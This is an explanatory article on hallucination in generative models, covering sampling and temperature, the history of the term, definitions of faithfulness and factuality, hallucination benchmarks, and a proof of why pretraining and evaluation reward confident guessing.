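# Hallucinations in Generative Models: Useful Predictions, Misleading Errors and How Teams Test for Them

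## What a generative model does and where the word hallucination comes from

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on many examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which generate text. A hallucination is content from a generative model that its source or the known facts do not support. The source is the document, data or prompt the output should be based on. Familiar examples include a citation of an article nobody wrote and a court ruling no judge gave. The definition also covers detail that software adds to a blurred photograph, and some content of this sort is useful. Researchers have used the word for both the fault and the useful technique for about forty years.

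### Predicting the next token

Training gives a model a probability distribution that assigns higher probability to outputs that resemble the training examples. The model generates new outputs by drawing at random from this distribution, so likely outputs come up more often than unlikely ones.

Most language models generate text one token at a time, because nobody could list every possible page of text with its probability. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

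A model might be given the unfinished sentence "The river that flows through Braunschweig is the". Braunschweig is a city in northern Germany, and its river is the Oker. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model gives "O" a probability of 70%, "We" 20% and "E" 10%, and the program draws "O". For the next token, the model gives "ker" a probability of 50%, "der" 30%, "ste" 15% and "cker" 5%. Drawing "ker" gives the right river. Drawing "der" gives the Oder, which runs along the Polish border, and "ste" gives the Oste, a smaller river in the same region as Braunschweig. Drawing "cker" gives "Ocker", which is not a river. Whichever token is drawn, the next one is probably a full stop.

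The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so this model answers "Oker" 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time. If "We" always leads to "Weser" and "E" to "Elbe", "Oker" is still the single most probable answer, but the model is wrong 65% of the time.

The temperature setting changes these odds. The model's raw output is a score *z* for each token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

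P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. A value of 1 leaves the trained distribution as it is. A lower value concentrates probability on the leading tokens and a higher one spreads it out. For the second draw in the example, the effect is as follows.

| Piece after "O" | River | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ker | Oker (correct) | 68% | 50% | 38% |
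| der | Oder | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| ste | Oste | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| cker | Ocker (no such river) | 1% | 5% | 12% |

With the same temperature on both draws, the chance of the full correct answer is 62% at 0.5 and 20% at 2. Near zero, the program picks the most likely token every time. That helps here only because the right token has the highest probability in this invented example. If "der" had been the most likely token, a low temperature would have produced the Oder almost every time.

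Programs also discard the less probable tokens before they draw. They may keep only the *k* most probable tokens (top-k), only the most probable tokens that together reach, say, 95% of the probability (top-p), or only tokens above a minimum probability (min-p). In *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026) asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3 the Braunschweig question at a temperature of 0.8. With no minimum probability, the model answered the "Ocker". With a minimum of 6%, it answered the Oste. At 15%, it named the Oder and then added, in the same sentence, that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. They see a trend towards truthfulness in that last answer, but the evidence is thin, since they report one answer per setting and none of the answers names the Oker. Sampling settings only shift weight among continuations to which the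 model already assigns a high probability, so they cannot supply a fact about rivers that the model lacks.

### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

The probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and have it predict each next token. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains the procedure with single letters. The word "hello" provides four training examples: "e" should be likely after "h", "l" after "he", "l" again after "hel", and "o" after "hell". Because the first "l" is followed by another "l" and the second by "o", the model has to take all the preceding letters into account. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever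 text it receives.

Sometimes even an excellent model can't work out the next word from the preceding text. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "my friend Mr." The next word must be a surname, and the model can do little better than favour common ones such as Smith. Pretraining rewards this kind of guessing, and that reward is one of the statistical causes of hallucination.

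Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other programs give its outputs. Because "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, post-training can make it more or less probable. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies also reduce hallucinations at this stage to a level they consider acceptable.

Retrieval happens later, when somebody uses the system. A search program looks for passages relevant to the question, on the web or in a chosen set of documents, and places them in the prompt. If one of those passages mentions the Oker, "ker" becomes far more probable. Readers can also check the answer against the passages. However, the model still samples its answer token by token and can produce a sentence that the passages do not support.

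### Images and video

Many image and video generators are diffusion models. Developers take real pictures, add random noise in amounts from a faint grain to complete static, and train the model to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps, while a text description steers the estimates. Different starting static gives a different picture. Like a language model choosing words, the program draws from a learned distribution, and it fills the frame with what pictures of that kind usually contain. OpenAI's video generator Sora produced a convincing clip of a steam train on the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland, but it showed two railway tracks where the real viaduct has one.

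Removing all the randomness can make a model's output worse. Fingscheidt and colleagues tested this with a generator of driving videos that predicts patches of each image as tokens, much as a language model predicts text. When the program always took the most probable patch, the video froze after four frames, because the most likely next image is one in which nothing has changed. When it drew from the 50 most probable patches, a crossing car turned left and drove out of view. When it drew from the top 500, a pedestrian led a horse across the street and mounted it in the middle of the crossing. They conclude that such systems need a moderate amount of hallucination to be useful. But they use "hallucination" to mean the randomness itself, so by their definition an accurate output can also be a hallucination.

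### Correct answers, inventions and fiction

A model draws "Oker" and "Oder" at random from the same distribution, and it writes fiction by the same process. Given the opening "In the kingdom of Vell, the river below the castle is the", it will supply a name, and readers won't mind that the river does not exist. In all three cases the program computes scores, converts them to probabilities and draws from them. Sampling itself never compares the text with a map. The differences between these cases lie outside the model, in the geography of northern Germany and in whether the reader wanted a fact or a story.

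In an early example from Karpathy, a small network trained on Wikipedia learned to write passable imitations of its articles, one letter at a time, with links, headings and correctly closed brackets. One imitation contained a Yahoo web address that did not exist, and Karpathy remarked that the model had "just hallucinated it". The network could learn to close brackets because they follow the same rule in every article, but a real address is a particular fact, and the network had learned only what addresses look like. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that he later called language models "dream machines". In his view, they are always dreaming, and people call it hallucination only when the output is wrong.

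### The history of the word

Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, shows that the term is decades older than the 2015 Karpathy post that several journalists have credited with coining it. Pearson also shows that the term has two largely separate histories, one in work on text and one in work on images.

In text processing, "hallucination" meant a fault from the start. Tait's 1982 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, discussed FRUMP, an earlier program that tended to find an expected story in a text, whatever the text actually said. Tait called this the "hallucination of matches", in a passage that Pearson quotes, and objected above all that the program did not report any difficulty. Tait thought it would probably be better for such a program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text.

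Image researchers used "hallucination" for something they wanted a network to do. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to build a network that would clean up noisy fingerprints. The first stage, called "hallucination", was to get the network to produce clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input. Mjolsness would then modify the network so that a real, noisy print led to a clean pattern close to it.

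In the best-known work in this line, *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) wanted to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage. Their method could combine a few images of 12 by 16 pixels into one of 96 by 128. For each point in the enlarged picture, the algorithm found the training photograph that looked most similar there at low resolution and copied its fine detail. It then computed the image that best fitted both the copied detail and the original pixels. The results showed eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence, and Baker and Kanade wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". The method clearly beat ordinary interpolation on faces but did worse on a mixed set of other pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, because what it had learned about faces did not apply.

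They also acknowledged that the procedure adds no new information to the picture. They still expected it to help people, because someone asked to recognise a face would be much more confident with the larger image. That added confidence is also a danger if the face is evidence in a police inquiry, because the viewer has no more information than before.

The use of "hallucination" to mean a fault became prominent when neural networks took over machine translation. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems on one kind of text and tested them on others. The German sentence "Schaue um dich herum" means "Look around you". A neural system trained on translations of the Koran rendered it as "Take heed of your own souls", and one trained on software texts as "Switches to paused". An older statistical system, trained on medical texts, gave "Schaue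 by dich around", which readers can see is useless. Koehn and Knowles worried that the fluent neural output would mislead anyone using it to get the gist of a foreign text. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, made the word a technical term for translations "completely untethered from the source material".

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) says that open-ended generation, such as storytelling, "requires the model to hallucinate text". But a summary should be faithful to its source document, so the paper counts any text that the document does not support as hallucinated. In one example, a summary turned the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith into "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defends borrowing the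 term from psychology, where a hallucination is "an unreal perception that feels real", because hallucinated text also reads as fluent and natural and is hard to spot at first glance.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought the word to the general public. People often ask chatbots questions without supplying a document, so "hallucination" increasingly meant a statement that is false about the world. In translation and summarisation, it had meant a statement that departs from a source. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers from 2013 to October 2023 and collected 333 that define the term. They found hardly any definitions from outside computer science before ChatGPT. The definitions they collected had no consistent meaning, and some contradicted each other.

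Many people dislike the word "hallucination". In medicine it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, adds that a model's errors do not, so far, correspond to any mental state. Østergaard and a co-author, in a psychiatric journal article cited by Maleki and colleagues, also object that the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia by linking the illness with a machine's faults. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025), argues that the word excuses developers for a predictable design failure, and suggests "model confabulation" among other terms. People confabulate when they fill a gap in memory with an invented account that they believe. This is a closer analogy because it involves no false perception, but Maleki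 and colleagues point out that confabulation is also associated with mental illness, and they prefer terms such as "fabrication". Pearson favours "bullshit", meaning speech that aims to sound right and is indifferent to truth, arguing that "hallucination" makes errors look like lapses in an otherwise accurate report. The way models generate text supports Pearson's argument, since the same sampling process produces both true and false sentences, although post-training and retrieval can make the true ones much more likely.

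## Unsupported, false and stated as fact

People may call a sentence a hallucination because it departs from a source, is false about the world, or states a guess as fact. All three faults can occur at once, as in an invented citation. A sentence can also have one fault without the others, so a single hallucination rate can hide very different problems.

An output is faithful if its source supports it, even if the source is wrong, and factual if it is true, even if the source doesn't mention it. Both terms work best for a single claim, a statement that a reader can check by itself, because a long answer usually mixes good claims with bad ones. Whether a claim counts as a guess depends on wording such as "probably" or "one option is", and on what the user asked for.

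### One news item and ten sentences

Suppose a local newspaper prints this invented item:

> The Tarnley footbridge reopened on Tuesday after eight months of repairs. The work cost £2.4 million. Rust had weakened the bridge's cables.

The reporter's one mistake was the length of the repairs, which took ten months. Someone then gives the item to a language model and asks for a summary or, in the last case below, a children's story. The model might write any of these sentences.

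| Sentence | Does the article support it? | Is it true? | Offered as | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopened on Tuesday. | Yes | Yes | Fact | Faithful and factual |
| The repairs took eight months. | Yes | No | Fact | Faithful, not factual |
| The repairs took ten months. | No, it conflicts | Yes | Fact | Intrinsic hallucination, factual |
| The work cost £4.2 million. | No, it conflicts | No | Fact | Intrinsic hallucination, not factual |
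| The bridge dates from 1931. | No mention | Yes | Fact | Extrinsic hallucination, factual |
| The mayor was the first to cross. | No mention | No | Fact | Extrinsic hallucination, not factual |
| Sensors on the cables now warn the council of rust. | No mention | No | Fact | Extrinsic hallucination, not factual |
| Sensors on the cables could warn the council of rust. | No mention | Yes, as a possibility | Suggestion | Extrinsic hallucination |
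| The closure probably hurt nearby shops. | No mention | Nobody has checked | Guess | Extrinsic hallucination |
| A troll under the bridge complained about the noise. | No mention | No | Fiction | Extrinsic hallucination, if the label applies at all |

The sentence about eight months repeats the newspaper's mistake. It is a faithful summary of the article, but it misinforms a resident who wants to know how long the bridge was shut. The correct figure, ten months, fails a comparison with the article because the article says eight. The 1931 date is true and may be helpful, but a reader who has only the article cannot tell it apart from the invented detail about the mayor. The two sentences about sensors express the same idea, but one states it as fact and the other as a suggestion. Only the one stated as fact could lead someone to believe that the bridge is safer than it is.

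### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The labels in the last column come from research on summaries. Maynez and colleagues don't count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. They call the remaining unsupported content intrinsic if it misrepresents information in the document and extrinsic if it adds information the document doesn't contain. The table above follows the slightly different definitions in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, where an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one can be neither supported nor contradicted by it.

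The two definitions can classify the same hallucination differently. One model in the Maynez study described Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". The article mentioned Khan and the office of mayor, but did not confirm that he had held it. Maynez and colleagues call this hallucination intrinsic because the model recombined terms from the article, but it is extrinsic under the survey's definition because nothing in the article contradicts it.

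The same study shows that a summary can be unfaithful to its source without being false. It used 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four written by different models and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators read each summary. All three agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, compared with 73.1% for the best model. The journalists' summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which the dataset separates from the rest, and these often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat.

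Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' sentences were true and checked only the models' hallucinations, using Wikipedia and Google. Over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were false. That figure is out of date because those models were far weaker than current ones. A faithfulness score would still not distinguish a journalist's background knowledge from a model's invention. The team would accept an addition if it improves the summary and is true given the document and background knowledge, but they acknowledge that their field has not agreed on this. According to the survey, researchers tolerate very few hallucinations in summaries and in text generated from tables of data, but more in open-ended conversation, where a system should also be engaging.

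Later authors have changed the meanings further. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that the model's training data does not support. By that definition, the 1931 date is not a hallucination if the model learned it in training. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines extrinsic content as content that is unsupported by the input and inconsistent with the training data. For models that describe pictures, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, use both words for types of factual error. The model makes an intrinsic error when it misdescribes the picture, and an extrinsic error when it describes the picture correctly but adds a false or unverifiable claim about the world.

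Researchers even use "factual hallucination" in opposite senses. Maynez and colleagues use it for a true statement that is not in the source document. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, use it for a false one, such as "The capital of Canada is Toronto". Anyone comparing published hallucination rates therefore has to check what each study counted. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that differences in results across benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also partly reflect different definitions.

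### Choosing what counts as true

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring these uses together by making evaluators state their assumptions. An evaluator first chooses a reference *W*, which might be a document, a database, the real world or the rules of a game. The evaluator then states which part of it bears on the prompt, and adopts a policy *P* for conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge". Given a prompt *x*, each claim *c* in the output receives one of three values:

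T(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

They count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In their opening example, a prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while one who studies answers to general questions might accept it as true.

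The same applies to the Tarnley sentences. If the article is the only authority, "ten months" is false and "eight months" is true. If the council's records are the authority, the reverse is true. The 1931 date is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues do not count an unknown claim as a hallucination, so the date is not one under their definition if the article is just one account among others. It could count as false if the evaluator treats the article as a complete account, as Liu and colleagues do in one of their examples. Maynez and colleagues would count the date as a hallucination in both cases.

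This approach also helps with fiction. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that creative writing may need additions to the source, so long as they fit general world knowledge and introduce no false facts. That condition would rule out the troll and most children's stories. It seems better to treat a request for fiction as a change of reference. The story then sets the facts, and the model makes an error if it contradicts them, for example by having the troll move out on one page and still live under the bridge on the next.

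Liu and colleagues require evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". They treat the second as a claim about probability, which an evaluator can test only if it is specific, as in "X is 70% likely". Under this rule, "The closure probably hurt nearby shops" does not become a hallucination just because one shop did well. A model can also wrongly remove a qualification that the source contained. For example, a summary might turn "The Earth was believed flat" into "The Earth was flat". This example comes from the first of three schemes for separating bad hallucinations from acceptable or even valuable ones.

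### Sorting by what readers accept

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, start from the observation that readers often value what a model adds. FaithBench is a collection of model-written summaries in which people have marked the hallucinations. Its definition covers only faithfulness, so if a passage states that water has a smell, "water is odorless" is a hallucination. It has three labels:

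- Questionable content is "not clearly a hallucination", and people would classify it differently. One example is a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes that becomes "almost 3 hours".
- Benign content is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome. An example is adding the first name Joe to a report about President Biden.
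- Unwanted content is clearly a hallucination and is not benign. It is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it. It is extrinsic if the passage does not support it, a reader could not infer it, and it is also not factual.

The last condition is another departure from the older definitions, since a true addition can no longer be extrinsic.

The summaries came from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, on which many models summarise the same passages. Bao and colleagues chose ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. To get difficult cases, they selected passages where automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed passages with stray captions, advertisements and other noise, 66 passages and 660 summaries remained. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the suspect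 words and explained why. At least two annotators read each summary, and it was given the worst label that any part of it received.

The annotators often disagreed. Bao and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.748 for telling fully consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable ones formed a third group. Even these figures are inflated, because the annotators had already discussed their disagreements. When they worked independently, agreement could be as low as 0.

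Two of FaithBench's published labels show that unsupported additions are hard to classify. One passage mentioned *Finding Dory*, its director and its screenwriters, and a summary called it a film. The annotators labelled this addition benign because general knowledge confirms it. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases on 22 February 2020, across China and more than two dozen other countries. A summary called them cases "of the disease", and the annotators labelled this unwanted and extrinsic. By FaithBench's own definition, the second label looks wrong, because general knowledge also confirms that these were cases of a disease, Covid-19.

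Which model does best also depends on which labels are counted. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of summaries with unwanted content, at 39.3%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 44.3%. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign content, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 62.3%, and GPT-4o had 65.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from fourth to joint seventh because benign content was the worst fault in 21.3% of its summaries. Each figure is based on only about 60 deliberately difficult summaries, so the figures don't show how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use.

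The researchers tested twelve automatic detectors, and even the best did little better than guessing. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's success rates on hallucinated summaries and on the others, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at 57.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowest at 44.9%. The scores are low partly because the summaries were selected because detectors disagreed about them. The test also counted benign content as acceptable, so a detector was penalized for correctly flagging an unsupported but true detail. The results date from 2024 and do not show how well current methods check a text against its source.

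### Sorting by what could come true

FaithBench treats an addition as harmless at best. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, look for additions with positive value, which they define as "realizable but non-realistic propositions". If *p* is the set of propositions that are true of reality and *q* the set of those that people could make true, the valuable hallucinations are

¬*p* ∩ *q*

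which means everything in *q* that is not in *p*. One of their examples is a design for a building that does not exist but that somebody could build. They add that people's feedback should decide how valuable such an idea is.

As the Tarnley sentences show, the set definition does not distinguish between ideas the model presents as proposals and ideas it presents as news. "Sensors on the cables now warn the council of rust" is untrue, but the council could make it true by buying sensors. The sentence is therefore valuable under the definition, even in a news summary, where it would mislead anyone worried about the bridge.

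Chen and Wang's main example has this fault. When someone asked the model ChatGLM to explain "CCCC formulas" in chemistry, it generated an explanation that the letters typically stand for "Concentration, Composition, Cross-Interaction, and Curvature" and a description of how chemists use the formulas. No such formulas exist in the scientific literature. Chen and Wang consider the answer valuable because it is internally consistent and might inspire research, but a student who repeated it in an exam would probably lose marks.

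They also tested whether a prompt can increase the valuable share. The model Qwen2.5 answered 450 questions from HalluQA, a hallucination test, first with a plain prompt and then with one that asked for its reasoning, its confidence and supporting information.

| Answers out of 450 | Plain prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 326 | 349 |
| Valuable hallucination | 8 | 8 |
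| Other hallucination | 116 | 93 |

Chen and Wang report that the share of hallucinations that were valuable rose from 6.45% to 7.92%. The share rose only because other hallucinations became rarer, while the number of valuable ones stayed at eight. That is too few to show much, and Chen and Wang acknowledge that the labels are subjective.

Chen and Wang compared the model's stated confidence (high, medium or low) with whether its answer was sound, a valuable hallucination or another kind of hallucination. The correlation was practically zero (0.009), so a reader who relied on the model's stated confidence in this experiment would have learned almost nothing about which answers to trust.

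### Sorting by originality and value

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, present a larger test called HIC-Bench, which separates "intelligent" from "defective" hallucinations. It contains 100 open-ended tasks in ten scientific fields. One task is to propose a transport technology that uses quantum levitation to reduce traffic congestion. Six models gave ten answers to each task, in at most 70 tokens. Two of the six models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also acted as judges and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value.

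An answer counts as an intelligent hallucination if it scores at least 4 for originality, at least 4 for value and at least 3 for feasibility. The judges mark a hallucination as defective if the answer contains false information, contradicts scientific principles, departs from reality or fails to address the question. An answer can also be neither. The two shares, *I* for intelligent and *D* for defective, combine into an overall score:

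IFS = 0.6 × *I* + 0.4 × (1 − *D* − *I*)

An intelligent answer therefore earns 0.6, an ordinary one 0.4 and a defective one nothing.

Yang and colleagues compared several prompts. The strict one asked for ideas that were feasible, new, valuable and logical. A second version added short reference texts from Wikipedia. The relaxed prompt dropped the demands for feasibility and logic. The table gives the percentage of answers in each class, with intelligent first and defective second.

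| Model | Strict | Strict with reference texts | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 / 1.2 | 49.0 / 0.2 | 71.1 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 / 3.2 | 9.8 / 2.2 | 22.2 / 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 / 1.3 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 18.6 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0 / 1.7 | 4.8 / 1.3 | 10.4 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2 / 8.7 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.3 / 4.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 8.3 / 2.6 |

The reference texts made both intelligent and defective answers less common in every model. The relaxed prompt made intelligent answers more common and defective ones less common, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds do not simply rise and fall together. Under the strict prompt, DeepSeek-R1 had an overall score of 50.0%, and the other five models ranged from 37.6% to 41.4%. A model that gave only sound, unoriginal answers would score 40%, so the overall score hardly distinguishes those five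 from such a model.

The more serious problem is that the definition of an intelligent hallucination does not require the answer to be a hallucination. A true, well-supported and original proposal would meet all three thresholds. Every prompt in the comparison also included an instruction to avoid "unsupported speculation". The 52.6% for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore the share of answers that two language models rated as good ideas, and it does not measure how many of those ideas depended on anything false or unsupported.

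The defective class is too broad in a similar way. One answer to the levitation task was that working with local governments can help a project comply with regulations. This is reasonable, but it counted as a defective hallucination because it does not address the task.

Human reviewers checked 600 answers in the field of artificial intelligence and confirmed 85.4% of the judges' "intelligent" labels and 95.7% of their "defective" labels. This suggests that the judges applied the criteria much as people would. The check does not test the criteria themselves, because the reviewers used the same ones.

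### The same sentence for different readers

The next table applies the three published definitions to the Tarnley sentences. HIC-Bench was made for scientific proposals, so the table uses it outside its intended purpose.

| Sentence | FaithBench | Valuable for Chen and Wang? | HIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repairs took eight months. | Consistent | No | Defective |
| The repairs took ten months. | Benign or unwanted | No, already true | Neither |
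| The work cost £4.2 million. | Unwanted, intrinsic | No | Defective |
| The bridge dates from 1931. | Benign | No, already true | Neither |
| The mayor was the first to cross. | Unwanted, extrinsic | No | Defective |
| Sensors now warn the council. | Unwanted, extrinsic | Yes | Defective |
| Sensors could warn the council. | Benign, if the reader welcomes it | Yes | Neither, as the idea is not new |
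| The closure probably hurt shops. | Benign or questionable | Unclear | Neither |
| A troll complained about the noise. | Unwanted, extrinsic | No | Defective |

No scheme gives a sensible answer in every case. FaithBench accepts the newspaper's mistake, as a test of faithfulness should. Chen and Wang's definition counts the imaginary sensors as acceptable. Two of the schemes classify the troll as a fault, although the user asked for a story, and the third assigns it no value.

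The correct figure of ten months is the hardest case to label in FaithBench because it fits two labels. The passage contradicts it, which makes it intrinsic and unwanted, but world knowledge supports it, which makes it benign if the reader finds it acceptable. A lawyer who needs to know exactly what the newspaper printed would not accept it, while a shopkeeper claiming compensation for lost trade would want the correct ten months rather than the article's eight. An annotator who doesn't know who the reader is has to guess. This may explain some of the disagreement among FaithBench's annotators, and if so, better instructions about wording would not remove it.

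Yang and colleagues accept a similar point when they let users change the weights in their formula. For work that requires accuracy, they try a weight of 0.1 for intelligent hallucinations and 0.9 for ordinary answers. The same original proposal that scored higher than an ordinary one under the standard weights then scores a ninth as much as the ordinary one.

Two further terms therefore describe both an output and what someone does with it. A misleading error is a false output that someone takes as fact and that changes what they conclude or do. A useful prediction is an unsupported output that improves decisions on average when people treat it as a guess and check it as carefully as the stakes require. "The repairs took eight months" can be a misleading error even though it is faithful to the article. "The closure probably hurt nearby shops" can be a useful prediction if it prompts the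 council to look at the shops' takings before planning the next closure.

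## Why models state guesses as facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, pretraining leaves a model with facts it can only guess, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing. They use "hallucination" to mean only a plausible falsehood. A revised version of their paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI.

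### Recognising errors and generating them

The proof uses a language model as a classifier, a program that sorts texts into valid ones and errors. If the classifier can't learn from the training data to tell the two apart, the model will also generate errors.

Let *X* be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. These two sets contain |*V*| and |*E*| texts, respectively. The training texts come from a distribution *p* in which errors have probability zero. The trained model has distribution *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of *E* under *p̂*.

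The classifier then takes a test called "Is it valid?". Half of the test consists of valid texts drawn from *p*, and half consists of errors drawn from *E* with equal probability. The classifier accepts a text *x* if *p̂*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*| and rejects it otherwise. The share of the test that it gets wrong is err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

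The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If *T* is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, then δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. One is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, since otherwise the classifier would have rejected it. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

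Now suppose the classifier rejects some valid texts. Valid texts make up only half the test, so doubling the part of err_iiv that comes from these rejections gives the total probability of rejected texts under *p*. The model's probability for rejected texts differs from that total by δ. Little of the model's probability for rejected texts can fall on valid ones, because there are at most |*V*| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest falls on errors.

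The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the classifier accepts a date only if its probability is above 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It gets half the test wrong and accepts nothing, so err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

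The bound must also hold for models that never make errors. In the lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) consider a model that always answers "I don't know". This model puts all its probability on one sentence that is much rarer in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero.

Pretraining tends to rule out such models because it pushes δ towards zero. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over texts drawn from *p*. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text in *T* by 1 + *a* and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The loss becomes

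*L*(*a*) = *L*(0) + log(1 + *a* · *p̂*(*T*)) − *p*(*T*) · log(1 + *a*)

At *a* = 0 the slope of this function is *p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*), and its size is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in *a* would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts. In their model of such facts, each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The bound then depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, *N*.

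The singleton rate is Alan Turing's estimate of how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a sample are about people who come up only once, then about 20% of further mentions will be about people who are not in the sample. A calibrated model states birthdays for these missing people roughly as often as real texts do, and almost all of the dates it gives for them are wrong.

With a probability of at least 99%,

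err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and δ = 0. The bound is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. The preprint and the *Nature* version have the same constants. With only a million examples, the allowance for chance is larger and the bound drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in the 100-million case, so no proof could raise the bound much. The 20% singleton rate is their illustration and not a measurement.

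Spelling is different because it follows recurring rules, like the closing brackets that Karpathy's network learned. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a program that can learn to sort pet photographs into cats and dogs, but not by the animals' birthdays. Models also rarely get a country's capital wrong. Capitals are arbitrary too, but they appear so often that their singleton rate is almost zero.

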